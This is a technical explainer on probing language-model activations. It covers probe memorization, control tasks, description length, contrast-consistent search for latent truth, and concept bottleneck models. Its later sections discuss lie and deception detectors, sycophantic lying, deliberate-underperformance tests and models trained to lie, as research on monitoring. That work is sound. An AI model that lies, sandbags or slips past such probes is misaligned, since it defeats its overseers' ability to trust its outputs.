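A linear probe computes w·x + b from an activation x and outputs yes if the result is positive. The weights w are a list of d numbers, one for each dimension of the activation, and b is a single number called the bias. The probe can fit any yes-or-no labelling of d + 1 points, provided that no flat surface of d − 1 dimensions contains them all. In two dimensions, for example, a straight line can separate three points in every possible way unless they all lie on one line.

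This works in any number of dimensions. Adding a 1 to the end of each activation turns the bias into one more weight. The points then form the rows of a square matrix X with d + 1 rows, which is invertible because the points are in general position. For any list y of +1s and −1s, the weights X⁻¹y produce exactly y.

A linear probe on activations of 4,096 numbers can get 1,000 training examples all correct even if the labels were chosen by coin flip, so its training accuracy shows nothing about the network. Even with 8,194 examples, the probe can perfectly fit half of all possible labellings.

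Real probing data are often in this range. *RAPTOR* (2026), a paper on regularized linear probes, checked six small training sets on 28 layers each. In 152 of the 168 cases, a linear classifier fitted the labels without error. The labels were real, so the activations may well contain information about them, but training accuracy can't show how much.

Researchers therefore test probes on held-out examples, where memorizing arbitrary labels doesn't help. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes on 13 language models to sort inputs into three classes. Accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.91 with real labels, but fell to chance (0.33) when the labels were shuffled. The accuracy on real labels can't come from memorizing individual examples, but it could still come from memorizing words, because new sentences mostly reuse words from the training examples.

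### Control tasks

Suppose we train a part-of-speech probe on thousands of sentences and test it on others. "The" is a determiner in both sets and "doctor" is nearly always a noun, so a probe that just memorizes each word's usual label will get most of the test right. It will fail on words that weren't in the training set and on some uses of words like "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Shuffling the labels of individual examples can't reveal this memorization, because the label for "doctor" then varies randomly from sentence to sentence and the word no longer has a usual label to memorize.

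Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, solved this by randomizing the labels word by word. They give each word type (each distinct word in the vocabulary) one random tag, drawn according to how common the tags are in the real data. The word keeps that tag in every sentence, so "doctor" might always be labeled a preposition. Knowing grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing words and memorizing their tags. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

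Hewitt and Liang tested ELMo, a 2018 language model with two context-sensitive layers, on English sentences labeled from a set of 45 part-of-speech tags. They compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which here had a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons between input and output. As a baseline, they also probed an untrained network that received ELMo's trained word vectors as input. The control figures below are the published accuracies minus the published selectivities, in percentage points.

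| Activations | Linear, real | Linear, control | Selectivity | MLP, real | MLP, control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

On layer 1, the linear probe got 97.2% of real tags and 71.2% of random tags right, so its selectivity is 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0. The MLP was only 0.1 percentage points more accurate on real tags but got 92.8% of random tags right, so its selectivity is 4.5. The MLP's greater capacity probably explains the gap. ELMo's activations have 1,024 dimensions, so the linear probe has about 46,000 weights, while the MLP has more than a million. By the earlier argument, a linear probe could store arbitrary tags for about 1,025 words if each word always had the same activation. That is far fewer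 than the whole vocabulary, but it could include the most common words, which make up much of any text.

With ten hidden neurons instead of 1,000, the MLP was still 97.2% accurate on real tags, but its accuracy on random tags dropped to 80.6%. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs and neurons during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe at the time, but it didn't reliably improve selectivity.

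In a harder task, the probe has to find each word's grammatical parent. The control randomly assigns each word type one of three parents: the word itself, the first word in the sentence or the last word. The MLP got 92.3% right on the real task and 93.0% on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7.

Selectivity also ranks the layers differently than accuracy does. Probes on layer 1 predict part of speech slightly more accurately than probes on layer 2, which hardly beat probes on the untrained network. But layer 2 has the highest selectivity of the three, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1 is slightly ahead in accuracy because probes can identify words more easily there.

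### Words seen and unseen in training

The control task measures how much a probe can memorize when it has no other way to succeed. With real tags, the probe may learn a general rule instead of memorizing. The MLP's selectivity of 4.5 therefore doesn't mean that memorization accounts for all but 4.5 points of its accuracy on real tags.

Rosa and colleagues make this objection in *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) and measure memorization on the real labels instead. Comparing test words that occurred in training with those that didn't would be unfair, because the new words are usually rarer. They therefore split the training sentences into two random halves and train the probe on only one. "Seen" words occur only in the half used for training, and "unseen" words occur only in the other half. The two groups are equally rare on average, so a gap in test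 accuracy between them measures memorization.

They tested part-of-speech probes on a network that translates Czech into English. The table gives accuracy on seen and unseen words, averaged over ten random splits.

| Activations | Probe | 50 training sentences | 30,000 training sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed vector per word | Linear | 98.5 / 74.3 | 93.5 / 88.0 |
| One fixed vector per word | MLP | 98.5 / 76.6 | 98.4 / 94.2 |
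| Dependent on context | Linear | 90.5 / 87.3 | 95.8 / 95.9 |
| Dependent on context | MLP | 97.7 / 93.3 | 97.7 / 96.1 |

With fixed vectors and 50 sentences, the linear probe scored 24 points lower on unseen words, as expected with few words to store and many dimensions to store them in. With activations that depend on context, the largest gap was 4.4 points. The linear probe's gap disappeared with enough data, and the MLP's was 1.6 points at 30,000 sentences. The languages and networks differ from Hewitt and Liang's, but the small gaps suggest that probes memorize much less on real tags than control tasks show they could.

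This test almost never includes common words. A word that occurs in ten training sentences has about a 1 in 512 chance of falling entirely into one half. Rosa and colleagues consider rare words more interesting, since a network benefits more from generalizing about them, but a probe has the most opportunity to memorize common words.

If a property depends only on the word itself, researchers can keep the training and test vocabularies separate. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) applies this to probes that count letters, such as the p's in "apple". Language models with up to 9 billion parameters were barely better than chance at stating the count, but the study found the count in their early and middle layers. Datta and colleagues argue that separate vocabularies make control tasks unnecessary. That is convincing for their single-token test, where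 no token is in both sets. In their whole-word tests, though, different words can share fragments, so a probe could learn that words with a certain ending tend to contain two e's.

### How many bits the labels take

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with description length, the measure that Ayonrinde and colleagues later applied to dictionaries. Here the data to transmit are the labels. Alice has both the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. In their *online code*, this works as follows:

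1. Alice sends the labels of a small first block without using a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe, from the same starting weights, on all the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. They train again on the larger set and continue until Bob has every label.

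If the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations),

where i runs from 1 to S − 1. With 45 tags, a label in the first block costs 5.49 bits. Later on, a correct label to which the probe gives a probability of 0.9 costs only 0.15 bits.

Random tags take many bits to encode because a probe can't predict a word's tag until the word has occurred. If 10,000 new words appear after the first block and all 45 tags are equally likely, encoding the tags of their first occurrences takes at least 54,900 bits on average, however good the probe is. With real tags, a probe that has learned what verbs have in common can often tag a new verb correctly, so it starts saving bits much sooner.

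Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's task, using an MLP with two hidden layers. Encoding the labels without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| Activations | Accuracy, real / control | Online code in kilobits, real / control |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

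The first row is the most informative. A word vector is the same in every sentence, so the probe can't distinguish the noun "love" from the verb, but it can learn the random tags, which depend only on the word. As a result, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones. The code for the random tags is still 75% longer, because the probe needs far more examples to reach that accuracy.

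Voita and Titov also use a *variational code*, in which Alice sends the probe's weights and the bits used to send them count directly toward the code length. The two codes give mostly similar results. As a side effect, the variational method removes unneeded neurons from the probe. On layer 1, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 neurons in its two hidden layers, compared with 272 and 260 for the probe for random tags.

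Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on the word vectors. In eight of them, accuracy did not rank the real task clearly above the control, but the code was shorter for the real task in all ten. Description length also separated trained networks from random ones better. In a similar part-of-speech task, a probe on ELMo's first layer was 97.8% accurate, compared with 95.7% for a version with random weights above the word vectors, but the online code took 192 kilobits for the trained network and 294 for the random one. The one exception among their seven tasks was deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, where the variational code was slightly shorter for the random network's second layer than for ELMo's, although the online code ranked them the other way.

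A single description length doesn't show how much a probe memorized, however, because it also depends on the amount of data. In the example with 10,000 new words, the unavoidable part of the description length is about half a bit per label in a corpus of 100,000 words but only 0.005 bits in one of 10 million. Comparisons therefore make sense only on the same dataset. Researchers still use the method. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025), a study of sound features, uses it because probes can score well even with random labels or untrained networks.

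### Should memorization count against a probe?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to penalizing probes for memorization. They point out that people learn words one at a time, so memory is part of knowing a language, and that choosing probes by selectivity favors those that memorize poorly. They also object that control tasks don't resemble language, because no word in them is ambiguous. The ideal "probe" for a control task is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for any word it hasn't seen.

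They argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe available. In their view, probing estimates mutual information, the number of bits that a representation R provides about a tag T. Any probe gives a lower bound,

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_probe(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag without the representation and H_probe is the average number of bits per tag the probe needs. A better probe raises the bound and so gets closer to the true value.

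But Pimentel and colleagues also prove that, under this definition, if a network gives every sentence different activations, those activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Researchers could therefore use a perfect probe to learn about English but not about the network. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easy the information is to extract. They leave open how to define ease of extraction, though description length is one candidate.

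Pimentel and colleagues propose *control functions* as an alternative to control tasks. These change the representation and keep the real labels. One replaces each activation with a fixed vector for the word, so comparing the two measures how much context adds. For English parts of speech, their probe needed 0.23 bits per tag with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, a set of fixed word vectors learned from large amounts of text. The gain is 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total uncertainty. BERT did better than fastText in only five of 11 languages, but it did better than an arbitrary vector for each word in all 11. A part-of-speech probe therefore mostly needs knowledge about single words, so the task is poorly suited to separating concepts from word lists.

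The objection about memory doesn't distinguish between word knowledge stored in the network and word knowledge stored in the probe. If the network has learned that "doctor" behaves like other nouns, a probe should get credit for finding that knowledge. But if the probe learned the label for "doctor" from its own training set, the network contributed only the word's identity. Accuracy on unseen words can distinguish these cases without penalizing a probe for being able to memorize. Selectivity penalizes that ability whether or not the probe used it, so Pimentel and colleagues are right on this point.

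In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a different problem. Hewitt and Liang say that only the probe itself can learn a control task, which implies that the network shouldn't affect control accuracy. Li and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. They used ordinary probes and a method that trains an artificial prefix to make GPT-2 produce the tags itself. The table gives accuracy on real and control tags.

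| Method | Trained GPT-2 | Random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 / 74.5 | 13.1 / 7.7 |
| MLP probe | 94.0 / 69.6 | 47.9 / 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 / 48.8 | 38.8 / 35.8 |

Control accuracy fell for every method when the network was random. Prompting had the lowest selectivity on trained GPT-2, which suggests that it relies most on memorization. But its accuracy on random GPT-2 barely beat always guessing the most common tag (12.6%), which suggests that it learns the least by itself.

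Control accuracy depends on the network because the probe has to recognize a word before it can recall the word's tag. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers already relies on this. A layer can therefore gain selectivity just by making words harder to recognize. The linear probe's selectivity rose by 5.4 points from ELMo's first layer to its second, while its accuracy on real tags fell by 0.6, so the whole gain came from lower control accuracy. Selectivity is safer for comparing probes on the same activations than for comparing layers or networks.

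Control functions may differ less from control tasks than their inventors thought, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that the two criteria are nearly equivalent for choosing a probe, and Belinkov's survey repeats this conclusion. Across more than 10,000 probe settings per language, the rank correlation between the criteria was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because measuring a single criterion by accuracy and by cross-entropy gave correlations just as low (0.06 to 0.18). But with correlations this low, the two criteria would often choose different probes.

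Their proof also assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation. That assumption fails in Hewitt and Liang's tasks because the representation identifies the word, and the word determines the label. This is how an MLP can predict 92.8% of the labels.

### Controls for large language models

Recent studies still use selectivity for properties of words. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured it at five depths in several models. In Qwen2.5-7B, tested on German, linear probes for inflection (a word's grammatical form, such as plural) had a selectivity of 0.29 at the first layer and 0.60 at the last. Selectivity for the lexeme, the dictionary word that a form belongs to, was never above 0.11. Identifying a word's lexeme is nearly the same task as recognizing the word, so the control task is probably about as easy as the real one. The low selectivity therefore doesn't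 show that the model fails to represent lexemes.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) applies controls to loss sensitivity instead of accuracy. It measures how sensitive a network's training loss is to changes along the directions a probe uses, then subtracts the same measure for a probe trained on random word labels. A positive result means that the network's predictions depend more on the real probe's directions than on directions that only help store words. In Pythia-1B, 59% of measurements were positive in the first 32 steps of training and 90% from step 64 onward. This is better evidence than selectivity that the network's predictions depend on what the probe found, though it doesn't show how the network uses it.

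Belinkov notes that control tasks are harder to design for whole sentences. A word occurs many times, so a probe can memorize its random label in training and use it in the test, but most sentences occur only once. If each sentence gets a random label, a probe will score at chance on new sentences however much it has memorized, and selectivity becomes accuracy minus chance. In their survey, Barez and colleagues recommend reporting control-task results for all probes, but they describe control tasks only as assigning random labels to inputs. Someone who followed that description could shuffle labels example by example and miss the memorization that Hewitt and Liang wanted to measure.

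*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) shows that shuffled labels can be a misleading baseline. Its probes scored 0.50, or chance, with shuffled labels. With real labels on an untrained network, median accuracy was 0.65 on one kind of activation and 0.80 on another. On trained networks it was at least 0.998. A researcher who compared only with shuffled labels would attribute to training up to 0.30 in accuracy that was already present in the untrained network.

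A better approach is to identify what a probe might memorize and randomize everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for probes that separate successful from failed activations in a model's step-by-step reasoning. Success rates differ between positions in the text, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the position. The researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate unchanged. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain their results.

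Another option is to measure how well a classifier does without the network. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a classifier on short runs of characters from the text and compared it with probes on the model's activations. It also held out entire types of scenario from training, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognizing a familiar setting. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to detect whether a model has already seen a benchmark's questions. It requires comparing the probe with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between old and new questions. If the questions differ in length or style, that classifier will separate them too, so only accuracy above its score can count as a sign that the model has already seen the old ones.

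## A truth score that any yes-or-no labelling can satisfy

The probes in the previous section learn from labels, which are a problem when the goal is to detect whether a language model is stating something it internally represents as false. People can't label statements whose truth they don't know, and a probe trained on their labels may learn what people believe instead of what is true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels by rewarding logically consistent answers. But randomly chosen answers would be just as consistent, as long as each statement and its negation got opposite answers.

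### Scoring answers by their consistency

The method turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and records the network's activation for each. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word. To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". A linear probe then turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1. These numbers, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text, are meant to be the probabilities that the texts are true. For each question, the loss is

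(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalizes the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to 0. The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two outputs means "true", so Burns and colleagues try both readings and report the higher accuracy.

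Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In another test, a prompt containing wrong answers lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth are likely to be consistent across negation.

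### Every labelling gets a perfect score

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that consistency doesn't single out truth. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, and take a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its loss on every question is

(h + (1 − h) − 1)² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0,

because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. CCS answers a question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which are both h, so this probe's answers match h exactly.

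A probe can reach a loss of zero whether its answers follow the truth, the presence of the word "cat" in the question, or a separate coin flip for each question. The same holds for all 2⁶⁰⁰ possible labellings of a 600-question dataset, so the loss can't favor truth over memorized answers to individual questions. Farquhar and colleagues also proved, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, that any probe can be changed to give any other set of answers without changing its loss, so truth has no advantage among imperfect probes either.

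The theorem doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can produce a given labelling, or that training would find it. Whether a linear probe can produce it depends mostly on how the number of questions compares with the size of the activations. If we extend the counting argument from the previous section to pairs, we find that a linear probe on activations of 4,096 numbers can typically get as close to zero loss as desired for almost any labelling of about 2,000 questions. The exceptions are the labellings that give every question the same answer. Subtracting the averages rules these out because it makes the probe's average output, before it is squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, the same for "Yes" and "No" texts.

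In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) showed that in practice the second term of the loss pulls the probe toward directions along which the activations vary most, because large activations push its outputs toward 0 or 1. They tested five datasets on which CCS had scored 87–100% with the language model Llama-2-7B. Average accuracy fell to 60–70% when they removed the second term, but stayed at 81–100% when they removed the consistency term instead. Burns and colleagues had similarly found that using the direction of greatest variance in the differences between paired activations gave 70.1% accuracy, almost as high as CCS.

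A random labelling is unlikely to match a direction of high variance, so CCS probes probably don't memorize individual questions very often. A probe that did would have chance accuracy on new questions. The more realistic danger is that a probe learns a prominent feature that many questions share, which would carry over to new questions from the same dataset.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding irrelevant features to prompts. They used three language models (Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL) and three datasets, and trained 50 CCS probes in each setting from different random starting weights.

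In the first experiment, each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. With Chinchilla, the accuracy of CCS at telling positive film reviews from negative ones dropped to 50%, which is chance. Many of the probes instead predicted with 100% accuracy which word the prompt ended in. A probe trained with labels still classified the reviews well, so the activations did contain the information about the reviews.

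The word appears in both texts of a pair, so a probe that detected only "Banana" would give both the same probability and be inconsistent. To get a low loss, the probe has to respond to a combination of label and word, with a high output for "positive" plus "Banana" or "negative" plus "Shed" and a low output for the other two pairings. Chinchilla's activations evidently contain a direction for this combination. Subtracting the averages doesn't remove it, because each average is taken over texts with both words.

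A more natural version introduces Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and randomly adds "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice, which is a surface feature of the text rather than an opinion.

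Word matching can't explain the third experiment, because the prompt gave no opinion about the text being classified. The task was to choose the text's topic, and the prompt showed Alice answering wrongly whenever the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. With Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies, while CCS did relatively well on other topics.

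T5-FLAN-XXL, which has extra training in following instructions, was more resistant to these distractions. Its probes clearly tracked Alice's stated opinion only after the prompt had repeated it several times, and they stayed accurate in the company experiment. The distractions' effect therefore depends on the model, as one would expect if the outcome depends on which feature is most prominent in the model's activations.

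CCS can also fail without a planted distraction. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested it on LLaMA 30B with simple sentences and their negations. The loss was very low, between 0.003 and 0.013, while a probe with one fixed output can't get below 0.20. But accuracy was only 50–57%. In two of the three layers tested, the probe had learned to detect the negation, giving sentences without one an average probability of at least 0.97 and sentences with one at most 0.04. Subtracting each group's average would have prevented this in a linear probe, but this probe had a hidden layer, which can separate two groups that have the same average.

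### Training on true and false statements

Labels prevent most of these failures, but they can't distinguish truth from a feature that coincides with it in the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann also trained probes on labeled statements about animals, cities and other topics. The probes were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts, a topic missing from their training data. On negated versions of those facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were 37–41% accurate, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

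Accuracy below chance means that the probe found a feature that tends to predict the wrong label for negated statements. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggest that one such feature is close association. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first statement is true. Another candidate is the probability that the model assigns to a text. The correlation between truth and the probability assigned by LLaMA-2-70B was 0.85 for statements about cities, but −0.63 for the negated statements.

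To test the second explanation, Marks and Tegmark trained probes to distinguish probable from improbable text that stated no facts. These probes detected truth well on datasets where it correlated with probability, but did worse than chance where the correlation was negative. Probes trained on truth generalized much better in the larger models. In LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, probes trained only on statements like "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" were over 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. A probe that had memorized number words or a sentence template would be very unlikely to achieve this.

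Accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the direction a probe has found. Marks and Tegmark shifted LLaMA-2-13B's activations for false statements along each probe's direction and measured how far the model moved toward treating them as true, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (like a true statement). They trained two kinds of probe on statements about cities and their negations, and the two had very similar accuracy. The difference between the average true and false activations scored 0.85, while logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, scored 0.33. But a direction learned from probable text by the same averaging method scored 0.70, so a large effect doesn't prove that a direction represents truth.

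Better datasets can't rule out every alternative to truth. Levinstein and Herrmann note that a probe might detect whether a statement is both true and commonly believed. People can only label statements whose truth they know, so such a probe could do well on nearly any test set. Unsupervised training doesn't help, because the probabilities that a statement has both properties and that it lacks at least one also sum to 1.

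### Transfer in newer models

Truth probes on some larger models handle negation well. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct generalized to negated statements on all six topics tested, while probes on Llama-2-7B failed on all six. The layer also matters. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on similar facts from layer 4 onward. But in layers 4 to 10 they ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0, and they generalized well only in the middle layers. Someone who chose a layer by ordinary test accuracy could easily have picked one where the probe fails on negation.

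Results across different tasks are more mixed. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports poor transfer and concludes that models have no universal truth direction, partly because most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. That threshold is too loose to show that directions are orthogonal, because random directions usually have a similarity close to zero, and 0.4 would be a substantial overlap.

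In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary cosine similarity explained only 56% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on another. A version that gives more weight to directions along which the test activations vary explained 98%.

Their study of Llama-3.3-70B is good evidence that truth probes can transfer. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. They also transferred to some existing tests of deception, but were close to chance (AUROC of about 0.55) on two kinds of lying. The first was sycophantic lying, in which the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the second, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, and a true statement counts as a lie because it goes against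 what the user expects. The second failure may not be a fault in the probes, since a probe that tracked factual truth perfectly would get all of these labels wrong.

A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that the narrower probes missed it. However, they tested this probe on new examples from the same datasets, which doesn't show that it would work on another kind of lie. A linear probe can also add several narrow directions together. If each narrow direction varies with truth only in its own dataset, the sum will separate true from false in all of them, even if the model has no shared representation of truth. Consistent with this, they found that pushing activations along the narrow directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while pushing along the general direction made it slightly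 worse.

Deception probes seem to transfer less well. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the best universal probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, compared with 0.108 when they matched a probe to each type of deception. The second figure is an upper limit because they chose the matches after seeing the results. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) suggest an explanation from work on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The directions a probe weights most heavily appear to encode surface features of its training data, while more abstract directions transfer better. They had a language model pick out the abstract directions from examples, then trained probes on those alone. This closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and the best achievable one on a test about reporting insider trading,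 but only 25% on a test about deliberate underperformance.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested two kinds of probe and two other detectors on 31 models that prompts had induced to lie. All four worked better on more capable models. Both probes then did much worse on 13 models that Cooney had trained to lie. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify what these models believed.

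### Controls for truth probes

Testing a probe on a new dataset helps only if the feature the probe might have learned by mistake is absent or reversed in that dataset. In *Rift* (2026), probes for lying transferred between geography, science and history with an AUROC of up to 1.000. But all the lies followed the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probes may have learned the template. Each topic also had only 12 facts. A stricter test would train on one format of lie and test on another.

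More varied training data can also help. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), probes trained on word definitions, which cover many topics, transferred better than those trained on the locations of cities. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) balances its labels so that features of the answer alone carry no information about whether it is correct.

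Another control, used by Farquhar and colleagues, is to add a distractor and score the probe on both the distractor and the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, extended this to more realistic data and more methods, including prompting. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a correct and an incorrect solution to each math problem and altered one at random, by making a character in the prompt agree with it, adding punctuation or changing its tense. The character's agreement lowered accuracy most, while changing the tense barely affected it. On real political statements, most methods sorted by political leaning even though the prompt was about factual accuracy. Combining several probes avoided this on the political data but didn't help on a similar test with online comments.

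Once researchers know about a distractor, they can sometimes remove it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar pairs of activations and subtracts the averages within each group. If one group contained all the "Banana" prompts and another all the "Shed" prompts, a linear probe could no longer give every prompt in a group the same answer, so it couldn't label questions by the added word. The method depends on the distractor being prominent enough to form the groups.

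Both Farquhar and colleagues and Canavan and colleagues use probes with random weights as a baseline. CCS needs one because researchers report the better of two readings. With 400 test questions, this would give coin-flip answers an average accuracy of 52%, and choosing the best layer as well would raise the average further. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports CCS accuracies of 67% on math problems, 63% on questions about common misconceptions and 53% on judging which of two chatbot answers is better, using the best layer and the better reading each time. Without a random probe for comparison, the 53% is hard to tell from chance.

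A random property, like the random tags in control tasks, would be a stricter baseline than random weights. Researchers could train a probe on a coin-flip label for each question, then compare its CCS loss on new questions with the supposed truth probe's. The coin-flip probe would probably be less consistent there, so a truth probe that did no better would be suspect. But a probe that tracked "Banana" would keep its low loss on any new question that ended in "Banana" or "Shed", so this comparison can't replace the planted distractors.

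Both kinds of control still need some questions with known answers. *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised*, Canavan and colleagues' summary of their study, gives the example of looking for AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Nobody would have labels for those cases, so a probe that had learned the wrong feature could go undetected until it failed badly.

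## Concept bottlenecks that score well by recognizing the class

In a *concept bottleneck model*, the designers choose the concepts in advance and train one layer of the network to output them, whereas a truth probe looks for a concept that the network wasn't trained to represent. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built such models for knee X-rays and bird photographs. In the bird model, one part of the network, g, turns an image x into a list of numbers, ĉ = g(x), one for each concept, such as "yellow beak". Another part, f, predicts the species from that list alone. This should let a person see why the model chose a species and correct a mistaken concept to get a better answer.

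Each concept output is a unit. Researchers usually judge concept bottleneck models by two scores. Concept accuracy is the share of concept outputs that match the labels, and task accuracy is the share of images whose species the model gets right. On the birds, Koh and colleagues reported a concept accuracy of about 97% and a task accuracy of 76–80%, compared with 82.5% for an ordinary network. But on this dataset a model can get a perfect score on both without using any information from the birds' beaks.

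How f learns will matter later. In *independent* training, f learns from the concept labels, and in *sequential* training it learns from the outputs of a finished g. *Joint* training adjusts f and g together to minimize

species loss + λ · concept loss.

Joint training gave the 80% task accuracy, with λ set to only 0.01.

### One list of labels for each species

The photographs come from CUB, a collection of 11,788 pictures of 200 bird species. For each picture, one online worker marked which of 312 features were present. Koh and colleagues found these labels noisy and replaced each one with the majority label for its species. If more than half of the crow pictures have the label "black wings", every crow picture gets it. According to *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), researchers also drop features present in fewer than ten species, which leaves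 112.

Suppose a dataset has three photos of species P, three of species Q, and three concepts: yellow beak, striped wings and white tail.

| Photo | Visible in the photo | Label after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| P, side view | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| P, beak hidden | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| P, unusual white tail | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Q, side view | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Q, tail hidden | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
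| Q, young bird with striped wings | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

A class recognizer tells the species apart by some other cue, such as the shape of the head, and outputs 1, 1, 0 for every P and 0, 0, 1 for every Q. It matches all 18 labels. An accurate observer, which outputs exactly what is visible, matches only 14, or 78%. Task accuracy doesn't distinguish them, because f could correctly predict the species of all six birds from either one's outputs.

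The class recognizer relies on a quirk of the dataset, not on stored individual photos, so it will get new photos of P and Q right. It would fail on a third species that had P's head and a black beak.

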